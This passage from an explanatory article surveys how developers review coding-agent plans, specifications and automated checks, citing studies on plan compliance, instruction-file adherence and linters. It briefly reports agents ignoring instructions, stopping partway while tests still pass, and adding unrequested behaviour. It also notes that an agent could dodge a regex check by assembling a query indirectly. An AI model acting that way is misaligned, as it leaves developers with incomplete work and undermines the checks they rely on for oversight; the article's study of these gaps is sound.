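Participants felt more in control with Waypoint and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38 on a five-point scale). Fifteen of the 16 said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But when they answered three questions from memory about the codebase and the plan, their scores did not differ significantly between the tools. Such a small test could easily miss a modest improvement. The result is still a reason for caution, because a format that raises confidence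 more than understanding could lead people to approve bad plans. Felder and colleagues cite earlier research on AI agents for everyday tasks in which plausible plans encouraged misplaced trust.

### How long a plan takes to review

Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 8.2 minutes in ordinary plan mode and 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Participants asked for 21 revisions with each tool, so the extra time did not come from more revisions.

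At roughly 300 lines an hour, a reviewer could read about 90 lines of code in 18 minutes and about 40 in 8 minutes. Both Karakeep features needed changes to the database, the interface and the code connecting them, and one implementation added filters across 34 files. A plan for work of that size is almost certainly quicker to read than the code, although the study did not time anyone reading both.

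Reviewing a plan saves the developer time overall only if they then read less code, and the ten interviewees differed on whether they did. One spent under five minutes on a plan and then inspected the code line by line. Another barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the design in the plan, and they used the plan to choose which core parts to inspect. When the same person had worked without plans, they ended up with "a huge changeset that I cannot review", so a plan can also help by keeping the change to a manageable size.

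For small changes, planning may take more time than it saves. Two interviewees said it could slow them down, and one participant in the Waypoint study would use the tool for a new feature but not for a minor bug fix.

### Whether the code follows the plan

Anyone who reads the plan instead of the code relies on the agent to do what it proposed. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents stick to a plan across 21,120 trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's run) from four models working on two sets of real programming problems. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix.

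The compliance score is the cube root of the product of three numbers: the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, the share that it carried out in the right order, and a number that falls below 1 if the agent added phases of its own. An agent that completes only two of the four phases, finding the code and fixing it, scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for adding nothing. Its compliance score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63.

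All four models departed from the standard plan to some extent. Devstral-small followed the plan's phases closely but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test on easy problems, and the two DeepSeek models left out phases or changed their order. When the researchers asked for the fix before the reproducing test, Devstral-small still wrote the test first. Agents also drift from the plan as a run gets longer, perhaps because the plan makes up less of the context as file contents and error messages accumulate. All four models solved more problems when the researchers repeated the plan every five steps.

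A departure from the plan isn't always a mistake. Some models wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug because the plan required one, then repeatedly tried to satisfy that test without making progress. Without a plan, they skipped the test and fixed the bug. Overall, though, every model solved fewer problems without the standard plan than with it.

Liu and colleagues also found that a plan with a phase missing could be worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out testing the fix. Some of the harm came from formatting errors. When the plan left out the reproducing test, DeepSeek-R1 failed in 349 cases because it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format. The four models tested are well behind the best current ones. The plans were generic working procedures, so the study can't establish how closely an agent follows a design that a developer has approved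 for a particular feature.

Felder and colleagues came closer to testing that. They had agents implement all 32 accepted Karakeep plans without human intervention, and ran 16 more implementations with no plan. All 48 passed every test of the required behaviour, so on this measure planning made no difference. But the tests did not cover the interface or the background programs that keep the search index up to date, so a recycle bin with the index fault could have passed them all.

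The researchers also traced 51 specific requests that participants had added to their plans. Agents carried out 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. One participant had asked for a shared piece of code for reading bookmarks, to avoid editing 83 places separately. The agent created it but used it in only one place and edited the others individually.

Waypoint's higher rate may owe much to its instructions to the agent rather than to better review. It tells the agent to check each criterion during implementation and record evidence, and six of the seven requests that agents ignored in ordinary plans concerned planned tests, final checks or working in small stages. The requests also came from only 13 people and differed between the two tools. The whole Waypoint workflow took the agent longer (21.7 minutes per implementation against 15.0) and cost more ($4.15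 against $3.29).

An approved plan is still useful when the agent departs from it. One implementation from an ordinary plan passed all the researchers' tests, although the agent stopped after the server code and never made the planned web and mobile changes. Such omissions are hard to see by reading the changed lines, but a reviewer can use the plan as a list of what should be there. This helps only if someone compares the code with the plan. Some developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they treated the plan as a substitute for the code, so they did not make that comparison.

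### What makes a plan reviewable

Waypoint's format addresses the unstated premise in step 3 by making the agent list its **assumptions with their evidence**. For each assumption, the agent has to name the file and function where it saw the fact, cite an outside source, link to a planned check that will test it, or say that the assumption is unsupported and describe what happens if it is wrong. In the recycle-bin plan, the entry would be "search reads the database", with a link to the old search function. A developer who opens the link may know that the team stopped using that function last year, but the link can still mislead someone who doesn't, because the function does read the database.

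The agent also has to list the alternatives it rejected for its important decisions. For example, it could have moved deleted notes into a separate table instead of marking them with a date. The indexing program would then have removed a note's entry automatically when the note left the main table, and put it back when the note was restored. A developer comparing the two designs has a reason to ask what else changes when a note leaves the main table, which leads them to check the index.

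A section on **the limits of what the agent inspected** lists the code, documents and outside systems that the agent looked at and those it could not reach. Entries such as "the indexing program, which is in another repository" and "the backup settings" would show the developer two places where their own knowledge matters most. The section can only include gaps the agent has identified, so it will omit the indexing program if the agent found no sign of it.

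**Checkable criteria** can expose a false assumption even when nobody spots it in the plan. "Search works correctly with deleted notes" is too vague. A better criterion is to delete a note, search for its title on the live search page and expect no results. This test runs the real search system, so it fails if the index still has the entry. A Waypoint criterion should include a command and an expected result wherever possible, and the remaining criteria are marked for a person to judge. The 16 Waypoint plans contained 210 criteria. Agents marked 161 as complete and attached evidence, and the other 49 still needed a person. The evidence is the agent's own record of its work, so an independent check requires running the commands again.

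Participants rated all of Waypoint's main features as very useful, but the study tested them together, so the results don't show which ones helped. Waypoint treats every assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it, because a long series of confirmations would encourage people to click through without reading. The accepted plan therefore doesn't show whether the developer checked the assumption about search or never read it.

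## Written specifications as the lasting reference

The plan for the recycle bin is little use once the team has merged the change. Suppose a year later someone asks an agent to add shared notebooks, in which several people can edit the same notes. Whoever reviews that work needs to know that only a note's owner may restore it, and nobody will look for that rule in step 4 of last year's plan. A specification keeps such rules where people and agents can find them.

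Four kinds of text describe the recycle bin, and they apply for different lengths of time.

| Text | Example | How long it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Add a recycle bin and keep deleted notes for 30 days" | One session with the agent |
| Plan | Add a "deleted on" date to each note and make search skip notes that have one | One change |
| Specification | A deleted note never appears in search results | Until the team changes its mind |
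| Test | Delete a note titled "Dentist", search for "Dentist" and expect no results | As long as the rule behind it |

If the team later moves deleted notes into a separate table, the plan becomes obsolete but the rule in the specification still holds. The rule also covers every note and every way of searching, including any added with shared notebooks, while the test checks only one note and one search.

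### Spec Kit and Kiro

In spec-driven development, a coding agent writes code from a specification that it or a developer wrote first. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them added in 2025 or later. Two prominent tools are Spec Kit, a free toolkit from GitHub that works with several coding agents, and Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

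GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* divides the work into four phases:

1. **Specification.** The developer describes what to build and why. The agent expands this into a document that covers what users will do, what counts as success and which edge cases matter. The developer checks that it captures what they want.
2. **Technical plan.** The developer supplies the architecture and constraints, such as the separate search index, and the agent proposes a design. The developer checks it against the real system.
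3. **Tasks.** The agent splits the plan into pieces small enough to build and test separately, and the developer looks for anything missing.
4. **Implementation.** The agent carries out the tasks, and the developer reviews the resulting changes.

GitHub expects the developer to check each phase before starting the next. The developer therefore has three documents to review in addition to the code, although the code should arrive in small, focused changes instead of thousands of lines at once. For smaller features, GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* offers a shorter path that leaves out some of the quality checks.

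Kiro produces separate files for the requirements, the technical design and the list of tasks, according to its *Concepts* page. Kiro calls the set a spec, although the design and the tasks are a plan. A developer can start from the requirements or, where technical limits decide what is possible, from the design. Kiro also has a Quick Spec mode, which asks its questions at the start and then generates all three files without stopping for approval, so a complete set of files does not prove that anyone approved the requirements.

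### Turning a vague requirement into EARS

Kiro writes its requirements in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. The basic sentence is "While [state], when [event], the [system] shall [response]", and the writer leaves out any condition that does not apply. Requirements for unwanted situations use a separate form, "If [problem], then the [system] shall [response]".

Take the requirement "Users can get deleted notes back for a while." In EARS it could become:

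- While a note is in the recycle bin, when its owner asks to restore it, the service shall return it to the owner's notes and to search results.
- If anyone other than the owner asks to restore a note, then the service shall refuse and leave the note in the bin.
- When a note has been in the bin for 30 days, the service shall erase it from the database.

The pattern makes the writer name who acts, what triggers the response and what the response is, which is why the sentences include the owner rule and the 30 days. Each sentence is also easy to turn into a test. But the writer can still overlook a rule, and the third sentence still leaves out last night's backup.

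### Three ways to use a specification

People use "spec-driven development" for three different practices, which Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, calls spec-first, spec-anchored and spec-as-source.

A **spec-first** team writes a specification for one task, then discards or archives it. The agent gets better instructions, but a person reviewing shared notebooks a year later has no up-to-date specification to consult.

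A **spec-anchored** team keeps the specification and edits it whenever the intended behaviour changes. Kiro supports this by letting the developer edit the requirements file and then refresh the design and tasks to match.

With **spec-as-source**, people edit only the specification, and an agent regenerates the code from it. The company Tessl built a tool that worked this way and marked the generated files with a warning not to edit them. Böckeler generated code from the same Tessl specification several times and got different results. The results became more repeatable only as the specification became more detailed. Regenerating the code to add one feature could therefore change any behaviour that the specification leaves open.

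Many specifications seem to be spec-first in practice, whatever their authors intended. In 266 active and popular repositories, Agarwal and colleagues found that 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit (a saved set of edits). That figure overstates the neglect, because the most common tool in the sample archives finished records and the count missed any edits made before archiving. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined a set of student projects and found that students or their agents edited 12% of specifications after implementation had started. Only 39% of the added lines came from commits that pointed to an existing specification, so a reader could not trace most of the code to one.

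### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

Some of the toolmakers Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said that reviewing a concise specification had replaced code review for them. Reviewing the specification would not have caught the missing owner check, because the team's specification stated from the start that only the owner could restore a note. A reviewer would have been right to approve it, even though the restore function let other people restore the note. Reviewing a specification can establish that the team is asking for the right thing, but a person or a tool still has to compare the code with it. Nearly all of the 21 practitioners interviewed relied mainly on tests that agents had written.

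**Length** is another difficulty. Gabriella Gonzalez argues in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that a specification precise enough to generate a working program reliably must closely resemble code. The example is Symphony, a program for managing coding agents that OpenAI published with a specification for others to build from. The specification contains database fields, formulas and near-code, and is a sixth as long as OpenAI's implementation. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to write Symphony in Haskell from this specification. The result had several bugs, and even after fixes it made no progress on a simple test task.

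A specification a sixth as long as the code would still save a lot of reading. At 300 lines an hour, 10,000 lines of code take 33 hours to read, and the specification would take under six. Gonzalez's single attempt doesn't show whether the specification was incomplete or the agent failed to follow it. The second is quite possible, since Gonzalez points out that most implementations of YAML, a common file format, depart from its very detailed specification. Either failure would be equally bad for someone who had read only the specification.

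The best reply is that a specification need not settle every choice. Hillel Wayne, quoted in *The Spec-Code Gap*, describes a specification as an abstraction that many possible programs satisfy, with fewer satisfying it as it becomes more precise. The note-taking service's specification, for example, can leave the restore function unnamed because users don't care what it is called. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had Claude Code build a small coding agent from a 926-word specification, and that agent then built another from the same text. This is an easy case, though, because the program is small and of a familiar kind, so the model can fill the gaps with what such programs usually do. A description that gives less guidance can leave major choices open. A speaker on a Thoughtworks podcast recalled that an agent might or might not add a database when the description didn't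 say whether to include one.

**Drift** means that the specification and the code no longer agree. Agarwal and colleagues separate two causes. The agent may depart from the specification while writing the code, or the code may change later without anyone updating the specification. They call the second cause spec decay. If the specification sets a 30-day limit for keeping deleted notes and the code uses 60 days, the agent may have made a mistake or the team may have changed the limit in a hurry. An automatic comparison can find the mismatch, but a person has to decide which number is right. Comparisons performed by agents are also unreliable, and one toolmaker's verification command worked only about half the time.

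Technical detail probably makes decay worse. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to classify a sample of 1,000 documents and estimated that 77.6% of specifications included implementation detail. Three-quarters of those named things like functions, file paths or library versions. A developer who tidies the code can make these details wrong without changing anything a user would notice.

People skim specifications as much as they skim plans. Most of the tool users in the interviews read only parts of their specifications or had other agents review them. Those who read everything usually worked where several people reviewed specifications together. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug in 2025, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit's documents were so long and repetitive that Böckeler would "rather review code than all these markdown files". Both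 tools have since added shorter workflows, but even short documents can total a lot of reading. In Agarwal and colleagues' repositories, the median number of specifications was 19 and the median length was 673 words, so a repository typical on both counts would contain nearly 13,000 words of specifications.

Reading only part of a specification can still be sensible. One toolmaker suggested that people read the problem statement, the key decisions and the acceptance criteria, and leave the rest as background for the agent. This works if a person considers those parts carefully. Otherwise, one agent may write the specification, the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding, and all three will be consistent with each other despite being wrong.

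### How much to specify

An article published by O'Reilly proposes giving a specification the amount of detail that minimizes total effort. A one-line prompt takes almost no effort to write, but someone then has to inspect the result, explain what is wrong and inspect it again. A full specification reduces the number of corrections but takes longer to write and must also be reviewed.

Suppose a developer spends ten minutes writing a specification for the recycle bin, and it leads to four corrections that take 15 minutes each, for a total of 70 minutes. A 40-minute specification that leaves one correction reduces the total to 55 minutes, while a two-hour specification that leaves none raises it to 120. These figures are invented and leave out faults that nobody notices. If a missing rule could expose private notes, a longer specification is worth writing even when it saves no working time.

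The article recommends a goal, a few examples, exclusions and acceptance criteria for a small task. It suggests more detail for predictable work such as data conversion, and for systems in which one agent's output becomes another's input. Exploratory work needs less detail, mainly limits on what must not happen. Many practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study already made a similar distinction, using specifications for large new features and skipping them for small fixes. Skipping them can cause problems later, because an urgent fix can make an older specification inaccurate by changing the behaviour it describes.

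The O'Reilly article also advises deleting design prose once the code and tests exist, and keeping only what code expresses badly, such as business reasons, safety constraints and promises to outsiders. For the recycle bin, the team would delete the description of the "deleted on" date and keep the owner rule, the 30 days and the promise about backups. This makes the specification shorter to review and removes the statements most likely to go out of date. An agent is also less likely to follow an obsolete design that it finds in the same folder as the current one.

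### The comparison with waterfall development

Critics see spec-driven development as a return to waterfall, the practice of completing requirements and design before building anything. Waterfall's main weakness is that people often discover what they want only by using the software, when the design is already hard to change. Böckeler is also sceptical of a lot of up-front specification, arguing that small, iterative steps have proved the best way for developers to stay in control of what they build.

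In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, Brooker (2026) replies that teams still work in cycles, but revise the specification instead of the code. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services and has written for Kiro's blog, so this is partly a defence of an Amazon product. The reply is sound for teams that revise their specifications, but the repository evidence suggests that many don't.

Even a specification that nobody revises can avoid waterfall's problem if it covers one small feature. An agent can build the recycle bin within hours, and the team can try it and change the rules the same day. The criticism applies much more strongly to a team that specifies a whole product before running any of it. Some people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed avoided this by building a prototype first when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted.

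### Evidence from controlled comparisons

The evidence that specifications improve results is thin. Agarwal and colleagues found only a few earlier studies, most of them small or carried out on the researchers' own systems. Their interviewees mostly thought specifications made agents more reliable, but could not separate the effect of specifications from that of better models. One team on Reddit reported that its spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) and took about twice as long, with no proof that the code was better.

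In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) ran a controlled experiment with 72 people who had studied requirements engineering. Each used GPT-4o, now an old model, to write one of two short Python programs. One group of 24 prompted it however they liked. Another first filled in a light template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third used a fuller template that also covered conditions that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties.

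| Group | Average failures in 33 hidden tests | Error in predicted pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| No specification | 21.54 | 23 points too high |
| Light template | 19.67 | 6 points too high |
| Full template | 11.38 | 22 points too low |

The light template made little difference, while the full one nearly halved the failures. The three groups differed significantly in a simple comparison, but the full template's advantage over free prompting was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for the task and corrected for multiple comparisons. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test. The hidden tests also included plausible rules that the task description had not mentioned, and the full template had headings for the same kinds of rule. It may help less with faults that its headings don't cover.

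Onagh and Nayebi conclude that explicit specifications improved people's judgement of the code. The full-template group's predictions were too pessimistic by about as much as those of the group without a specification were too optimistic. Too little confidence is the safer mistake for a reviewer because it leads to more checking.

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written specifications help coding agents when no person is involved. Agents had to rebuild 200 existing command-line programs from their documentation, and could run the originals but not see their code. The study compared agents that started coding directly with agents that received a specification from a separate agent, which had first explored the program. With a specification, the average share of hidden tests passed rose for all four models, by 2.7 to 7.2 percentage points. For GPT-5.5, the best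 of the four, it rose from 59.0% to 65.1%.

Some of that gain may come from the extra exploration rather than the form of the notes. The agents could also find the right behaviour by running the original program, whereas for a new feature it may exist only in the developer's head. *SWE-Proof* (2026) suggests that the benefit of a specification depends heavily on whether it is correct. Agents that wrote their own formal specifications, which a machine can check, resolved no more real software issues than agents without them. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the share resolved rose from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%.

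None of these experiments compared Spec Kit or Kiro with direct prompting on a team's own software, or measured whether reading a specification lets people safely read less code.

### Which decisions developers keep

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed developers in August and September 2026 about who should do what. The table gives answers from the 171 respondents who used coding agents.

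| Activity | Mainly or only the human | About equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve to be acceptable | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Developing and criticising ideas in a specification or plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |

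Most respondents wanted to keep control of the acceptance criteria but were more willing to share the work of developing a specification or plan. They were evenly divided over who should review the finished change. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and most respondents worked in Germany, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what developers elsewhere think. The researchers also asked who should do each activity, so the answers don't show what developers do in practice. A developer who believes that people should decide what is acceptable can still approve an agent's 16 acceptance criteria after reading only the first three.

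## Turning project rules into automated checks

A specification can include the rule that only a note's owner may restore it, but someone still has to check each change against that rule. For some rules, a program can check every change, so a person doesn't have to.

A project rule written as an automated check is a constraint, which a program enforces by preventing code that violates it from running or being merged. An instruction is text that the agent may ignore. Most lasting instructions are in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) argues that all such text is advisory and that teams should instead control agents with the tools long used to manage large groups of human programmers, such as access controls, type checkers and linters.

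### How often agents follow instruction files

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions from real projects with the code that agents then committed. A language model wrote a script to check each instruction, and the researchers ran the scripts for 2,053 instructions on the commits to which each instruction applied. On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of those commits. They always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

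That split is partly due to thin data, since the median instruction applied to only three commits. The scripts also made errors. One of the researchers inspected 94 and found that 67 did what the instruction required. The faulty ones most often treated an example in the file as the rule itself, which made them too strict. Many scripts also passed any code they had no evidence about. Both the thin data and the script errors make the average a rough guide.

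Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, measured compliance with a single rule more cleanly. They added one line to the instruction files of 86 programming tasks, telling the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" in every Python function it added or modified. A session passed only if all of those functions had the comment. In Claude Code, Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of sessions, depending on the wording, and Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%. Two open-weight models in a different harness complied in under 21%. Sonnet 5 complied most often with a direct command and least often with a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without..."). Agents may be more careful about rules that matter to the task, although giving a reason for the comment made no difference to Opus 5.

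Even 78% compliance is low for a rule that must always hold. If sessions are independent, the chance that ten in a row comply is about 8% (0.78¹⁰).

An agent also sometimes appears to follow a rule only because it would have done the same thing anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of rules overall, but between 66.1% and 78.6% of the rules that went against their usual behaviour. Those are the rules a team most needs to write down. Stronger models have been released since that study.

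Shortening the configuration file may not help much. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable difference in compliance between files of 25 and 500 lines. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote in a session, so session length may matter more than file length.

An agent can also follow a rule when it shouldn't. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word rules file. Two of the rules turned out to conflict: one required idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request, and the other told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents kept to the task. Codex CLI added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Each combination ran only once, so Codex CLI might not make the same choice again. But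 an instruction always leaves the agent to decide what takes priority, which is useful for rules with sensible exceptions but risky for rules that have none.

### What each kind of constraint excludes

The earliest constraints limit what an agent can do while it works. A permission rule makes the harness refuse certain tool calls, and a sandbox restricts the files and networks the agent's commands can reach. Winninger's proposed system runs the agent in a virtual machine and lets it contact only a short list of trusted domains. A permission rule that checks only the command has the same weakness as an approval prompt, because the command may not show which database a script will open. A network limit blocks the connection to the live database whatever the script contains. Neither permissions nor sandboxes check the code the agent writes.

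Type checkers and compilers reject code whose parts don't fit together, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. They catch more mistakes if the team designs its types to expose them. For example, if note IDs and user IDs have separate types instead of both being plain integers, the checker can reject a call that swaps them. Type checking can't catch someone writing 60 days instead of 30, because both are numbers.

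A linter parses each file into a tree and searches it for forbidden patterns. Standard rules cover mistakes that most projects want to avoid, so they miss much of what matters to a particular project. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in pull requests to ten open-source projects, most of them breaches of the project's own rules. Nine free analysis tools with their usual settings detected eight of the defects. A team has to write its own linter rules to catch the rest, and a rule that examines one file at a time will miss a fault that depends on two.

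Dependency rules cover some of those connections. A program reads the import statements, builds a graph of which modules use which, and rejects any link in a forbidden direction. For example, a rule might let the display code call the storage code but not the reverse. The graph doesn't include links made without an import. A component can therefore break a rule in the instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor, which forbids changing another component through that component's storage keys (the names under which it saves data), without the program detecting it.

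These checks can run from a hook, a command that starts automatically at a set moment, such as after every edit or before every commit, and returns any errors to the agent. The agent can then fix an error before it builds more code on top. Only fast checks are practical in a hook, and a check that runs halfway through a change may report an error the agent was about to fix.

A CI gate runs the checks on a clean copy of the finished change and blocks the merge if any of them fails. It catches changes that skipped a hook or worked only because of something on the developer's machine, and it can run checks that are too slow for a hook, such as a full set of tests. It enforces only the rules that someone has turned into checks.

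The last constraint applies after the merge. In a staged release, the team gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, watches error rates and response times, and then either extends the release or rolls it back. This limits how many people are affected by a fault that shows up in those measurements. But if the new version let a stranger restore someone else's note, that would cause no error, and the measurements would look normal. Rolling back also restores only the code, so any notes that a faulty job has already erased stay erased.

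### One rule as an instruction and as a check

The note-taking team wants all database access to notes in one place, so that rules about owners and deleted notes have to be right only there. Its instruction file contains this line:

> Only code in app/storage may query the notes table. Other modules must call a function in app/storage/notes.py.

A short Python program can enforce most of it:

```python
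import pathlib, re, sys

QUERY = re.compile(r"\b(from|join|into|update)\s+notes\b", re.IGNORECASE)
MESSAGE = "Only app/storage may query the notes table. ..."
failed = False

for path in pathlib.Path("app").rglob("*.py"):
    if path.is_relative_to("app/storage"):
        continue
    for number, line in enumerate(path.read_text().splitlines(), start=1):
        if QUERY.search(line):
            failed = True
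            print(f"{path}:{number}: {MESSAGE}")

sys.exit(1 if failed else 0)
```

The program goes through every Python file outside the storage module and looks for database commands that name the table, such as "SELECT title FROM notes". If it finds one, it prints the place and ends with exit code 1, which makes CI reject the change. The full message tells the agent how to repair the code:

```
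app/restore.py:14: Only app/storage may query the notes table.
Call a function in app/storage/notes.py instead. If none fits, add one
there that takes the user's ID and changes only notes that user owns.
```

An agent can still break the rule without triggering the check. If it stores the word "notes" in a variable and builds the query from that, no line contains the pattern. The team could prevent this by giving only the storage module a database login with access to the table, so that the database rejects queries to the table from any other code.

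The more important fault can occur in code that follows the rule completely. The agent follows the message and moves its query into app/storage/notes.py, but writes a function that takes only the note's ID and restores the note for whoever is logged in. The check passes because the query is now in the right module, but the code still doesn't verify that the user owns the note. The last sentence of the message makes this less likely, but it is only an instruction. With the rule in place, a reviewer at least knows which file to read.

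### How much feedback from checks helps

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested the same project rules as written instructions and as automated checks. A language model wrote instruction files for 12 open-source Python projects from their existing documentation and settings, and Sharma's tool turned the rules into 788 checks. An agent using GPT-5.2 then attempted 300 bug fixes in each of three conditions. When the agent had only the written instructions, 67.0% of its final changes broke no rule. The share was 88.3% when the checks also returned errors as the agent worked, and 50.3% when the feedback came instead from a second AI model that had read the rules.

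This comparison favored the checks because they also defined which changes counted as clean. The results on the projects' own tests are better evidence that the checks helped. By that measure, the agent fixed 57.3% of the bugs with the checks and 53.0% without them.

Three Claude models tried to repair the planted defects. They worked either from a general request to review the change against the project's conventions or from a checker's findings, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair. Wynter used a separate program to judge the results. The table shows how many of 125 attempts removed the defect, compiled and kept the feature.

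| Model | Working alone | With the checker's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% |

The gain came almost entirely from rules that an agent could not infer from the code. All three models repaired nearly every defect visible in the code alone. With the findings, the medium model did twice as well as the large model did without them, at about a fifth of the cost ($0.17 per change against $0.91).

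Wynter's company sells the checker. The checker detected all 31 planted defects, so the experiment measures how well agents use accurate findings, which is the best case. The agents could not compile code or run tests, and with those tools they might have done better with or without the checker. A checker that misses something can make an agent's repairs worse. One change broke four calls to a function, and the checker reported only one. In four of five attempts, the small model fixed only that call, although it had fixed all four every time without the checker.

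### From a repeated review comment to a check

Reviewers often discover a project's rules when they have to repeat the same comment. If a reviewer has asked three times for a query to go through the storage module, they can have an agent write a check for it, try the check on one file that should fail and one that should pass, and then run it on the whole codebase. Existing violations need to be fixed or listed as temporary exceptions, or every later change will fail. The check can then be added to CI so that reviewers no longer have to make the comment.

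Most of the work on an automated check comes at the start, while the time it saves grows with the number of changes. For example, a check might take two hours to write, try and approve, and catch a fault that occurs in 5% of changes and would otherwise take a reviewer five minutes each time. At 100 changes a week, the check saves 25 minutes a week and makes up for the two hours in about five weeks. At 1,000 changes a week, it does so in about half a week.

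The check still needs some maintenance. If someone renames the notes table, it will pass everything without raising an error. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) recommends new controls for any issue that keeps recurring, but also notes that a check may never fail either because the code is good or because the check no longer detects anything.

*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at GA technologies, a Japanese company, that turns old review comments into rules. A model, rather than a program, applies these rules, so they are closer to instructions than to constraints. According to the company's records, the system had an opportunity to use 464 rules over 65 days. It cited 259 of them in at least one comment, and 94 led to a recorded change in the code. Some of the unused rules may need more time to become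 relevant.

The rules also went beyond what reviewers had written. Asada and colleagues traced 56 clauses from 12 of the rules and found only two stated outright in the original discussion. Another 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had said, and the researchers could find no source for the other 16. One reviewer had asked for a limit on the number of IDs in a request. The resulting rule added a general warning about work that grows with the number of items, and two months later the system cited the rule against a notification inside a loop. That may have been good advice, but it didn't come from the reviewer, so whoever approves a new rule should read its wording as well as the comment it came from.

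### OpenAI's account of harness engineering

Harness engineering means improving what surrounds a model, such as documentation, tools and checks, so that the model's code needs less correction. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a product this way without writing any code by hand. In five months, Codex produced about a million lines of code, and the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Human review was optional, and agents did most of the reviewing.

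The team could hardly have read all the code. Reading a million lines at 300 lines an hour takes about 3,300 hours, which is more than three full-time engineers work in five months.

Instead, the engineers gave the code a fixed structure. Each part of the product had the same layers, from data types at one end to the user interface at the other, and custom linters rejected any dependency in the wrong direction. Other linters enforced rules for naming, file size and the format of log entries. Codex wrote all the linters, including error messages that explained how to fix each problem. When a review comment or a bug showed that a new rule was needed, the team added it to the documentation. If agents still broke the rule, the team enforced it in code. The engineers left other choices to Codex. For instance, they required the program to check the shape of incoming data but let Codex pick the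 library.

The team first tried one large instruction file. Lopopolo reports that it crowded out the task and went out of date, so the team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents. The team also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until background agents took over. The agents looked for code that broke the rules and proposed small fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

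This is a company's report on its own product, with no defect counts or comparison with another way of working. The claim that the project took a tenth of the usual time is the team's estimate. The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, and the team kept few merge gates because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That reasoning wouldn't suit a service that can expose private notes. Lopopolo warns that the results depend on this repository's tools, and that nobody yet knows if such a codebase stays coherent over years. The account is good evidence that a small team can run a project mainly through checks and agent review, but it can't show how much the linters contributed or how many faults got through.

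### False alarms, old habits and missing rules

The check on the notes table would also reject a harmless comment such as "copy the title from notes in the sidebar", because it contains the words "from notes". When Sharma's tool searched existing code for violations, human annotators agreed with 82.8% of a sample of its reports, so about one in six was wrong. Sharma accepts some false alarms in order to keep the checks strict. For example, the tool treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on every other package manager throughout the project, and the team has to add any exceptions.

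False alarms are a bigger problem when faults are rare. Suppose ten out of 1,000 changes break a rule. A check that catches all ten but also flags 2% of the other 990 will raise about 20 false alarms, so two-thirds of its reports will be wrong. In Dhuri's experiment, the checkers flagged 31 places in the agents' code, and all 31 were false alarms. People learn to ignore such checks, while an agent may rewrite correct code in response. Checks that are often wrong should warn instead of blocking, as Sharma's do when a model has to judge the intent of the code.

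An automated check can also enforce a convention that nobody chose deliberately. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* points out that an agent can't distinguish conventions a system depends on from those that are only habit. A linter written from existing code doesn't distinguish them either. If every function in the note-taking service happens to return a list, a rule that requires lists will stop the team from trying anything better. Writing the reason next to each rule helps later developers see when the rule no longer applies. *Agentic Code Quality* (2026) recommends relaxing constraints that help neither quality nor the flow of work. Teams may rarely do this. At GA technologies, 37 of 544 rules had been deleted by the end of the study, although many of the rules were only weeks old.

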